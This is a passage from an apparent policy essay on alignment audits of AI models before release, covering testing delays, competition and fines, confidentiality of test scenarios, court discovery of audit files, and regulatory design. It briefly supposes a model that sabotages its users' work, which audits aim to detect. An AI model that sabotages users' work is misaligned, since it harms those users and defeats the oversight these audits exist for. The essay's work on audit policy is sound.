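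However, most of the work in the illustrative estimate needn't delay a release. Auditors can write the plan before the model is ready, and AISI has found that this leaves less to do during the testing window. They can complete the file after the release, as financial auditors do. Extra runs add little time if the auditor can run many at once. If each run takes two hours and 50 run in parallel, 598 runs would take 24 hours and 947 would take 38.

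Three parts of a stricter system could cause real delay:

- restarting a test after repairing the harness
- waiting for an outside reviewer to approve the file before release
- running a registered follow-up of an unplanned finding

An outside reviewer could read most files after the release, and read them beforehand only if the audit had found something serious or departed far from its plan. Restarts and follow-ups are harder to postpone, because they happen when the auditor doesn't yet know whether the result can be trusted. The delay is justified if a follow-up shows that the model really does sabotage its users' work.

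Competition discourages developers from voluntarily delaying releases. A developer that tests for four weeks while its rivals test for one loses customers to them, even if every developer would prefer to test for longer. A legal requirement would remove much of this disadvantage, though not against companies outside the law's reach. The penalties would also need to be large enough to deter violations. If a week's delay costs $96 million and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, a developer that cared only about money would skip the test and pay the fine.

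Developers lose revenue when a release is late, and their customers have to wait for a better product. When testing is too short, people who never chose to use the model may bear some of the harm.

### Trade secrets and leaked tests

Developers also worry about what outsiders might learn. Charnock and colleagues give several examples. An evaluator who can retrain the model or inspect its safety filters learns information that would help an attacker if it leaked. The raw probabilities behind a model's answers can reveal details of its size and design. An evaluator who works for several developers might also accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

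Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and secure reading rooms. These safeguards take time from staff who may already be busy preparing the release. To reduce the burden, Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation and adopting common standards so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every term from scratch.

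Most of this concerns access to the model, and registering a plan or logging the runs requires no deeper access than the tests themselves. But the records create some risk, because transcripts may contain internal code, unreleased product plans or working attack methods, and someone has to guard them for as long as the rules require. A developer could keep the most sensitive transcripts on its own systems while the auditor kept a cryptographic hash of each. The auditor could then detect any alteration, though the developer could still refuse to hand the transcripts over. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion when a company withholds information without adequate justification, as financial auditors can.

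Auditors also have confidential material, above all their test scenarios. The European Commission's code forbids signatories from storing or analysing an outside evaluator's test runs without permission. Brundage and colleagues go further, calling for test environments that prevent the developer from observing the tests at all. Anthropic and AISI have tried software for this, called PySyft, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

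A leak could easily cost more than keeping the records did. If an auditor had written 46 scenarios by hand, at one working day each, replacing them would cost $92,000 at the same daily rate. The auditor would bear this cost unless the contract made the developer responsible for leaks on its side. Replacing leaked scenarios would cost much less if a program generated new ones for every audit, provided the program itself hadn't leaked.

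### Records that a court could demand

An honest audit file contains a lot of material that opposing lawyers could use against the developer. It might include a note from a researcher who thought a flagged transcript showed sabotage, a list of abandoned tests, and an email explaining why the company went ahead anyway. In a US lawsuit, the other side can usually demand relevant documents unless they are protected, for example as confidential legal advice. The SAFE AI Act would increase the legal risk by making developers liable for harm their models cause to third parties.

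Current laws give audit documents only limited protection from disclosure. The Illinois General Assembly exempted auditors' working papers from public-records requests when the state holds them, and California does the same for some confidential reports. These exemptions stop journalists from getting the documents from the state, but someone suing the developer can still ask a court for them.

Developers may respond by writing less down. Staff could discuss doubts by phone or route every awkward question through a lawyer to try to keep it confidential. The file would contain little more than the evidence in the company's favour, like the files Arthur Andersen had a policy of keeping. A rule requiring only "appropriate documentation" would not stop this, but one requiring a line for every run and a written verdict from every reader would be harder to evade.

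Good records can also protect a developer. California, New York and Illinois prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. If a model later causes harm, a dated plan and a complete log may be the best evidence that the company tested properly and believed what it published. This protection helps careful developers much more than careless ones.

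Legislators could make candour less risky by preventing claimants from using an auditor's dissenting note alone as proof of fault, while still letting courts see the underlying transcripts. The protection would have to be narrow, because if it covered the whole file, a developer could hide evidence of a known danger by placing it in an audit. Brundage and colleagues similarly want legal protection for safety researchers and auditors to depend on following good practice, so that it doesn't leave a gap in liability.

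### Rules that go out of date

Another objection is that AI changes too quickly for detailed legal requirements. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because prescriptive rules can't keep up with the technology. A law that specified 598 runs, or named today's best scenarios, would soon be outdated, and developers would have to keep paying for tests that were no longer very informative.

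This is a good argument against writing the tests into law, but a weaker one against requiring developers to write down their own plans. A registration rule can let the auditor choose the scenarios, the number of runs and the decision rule, and change any of them with an explanation. The duty to disclose abandoned tests would also still apply if testing methods changed completely.

Legislators can let another body set and revise the details. New York gave a state office the power to add reporting requirements. In November 2026 the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state could start with a small requirement, such as a count of the alignment audits begun and completed for each model, and see what that costs before adding more.
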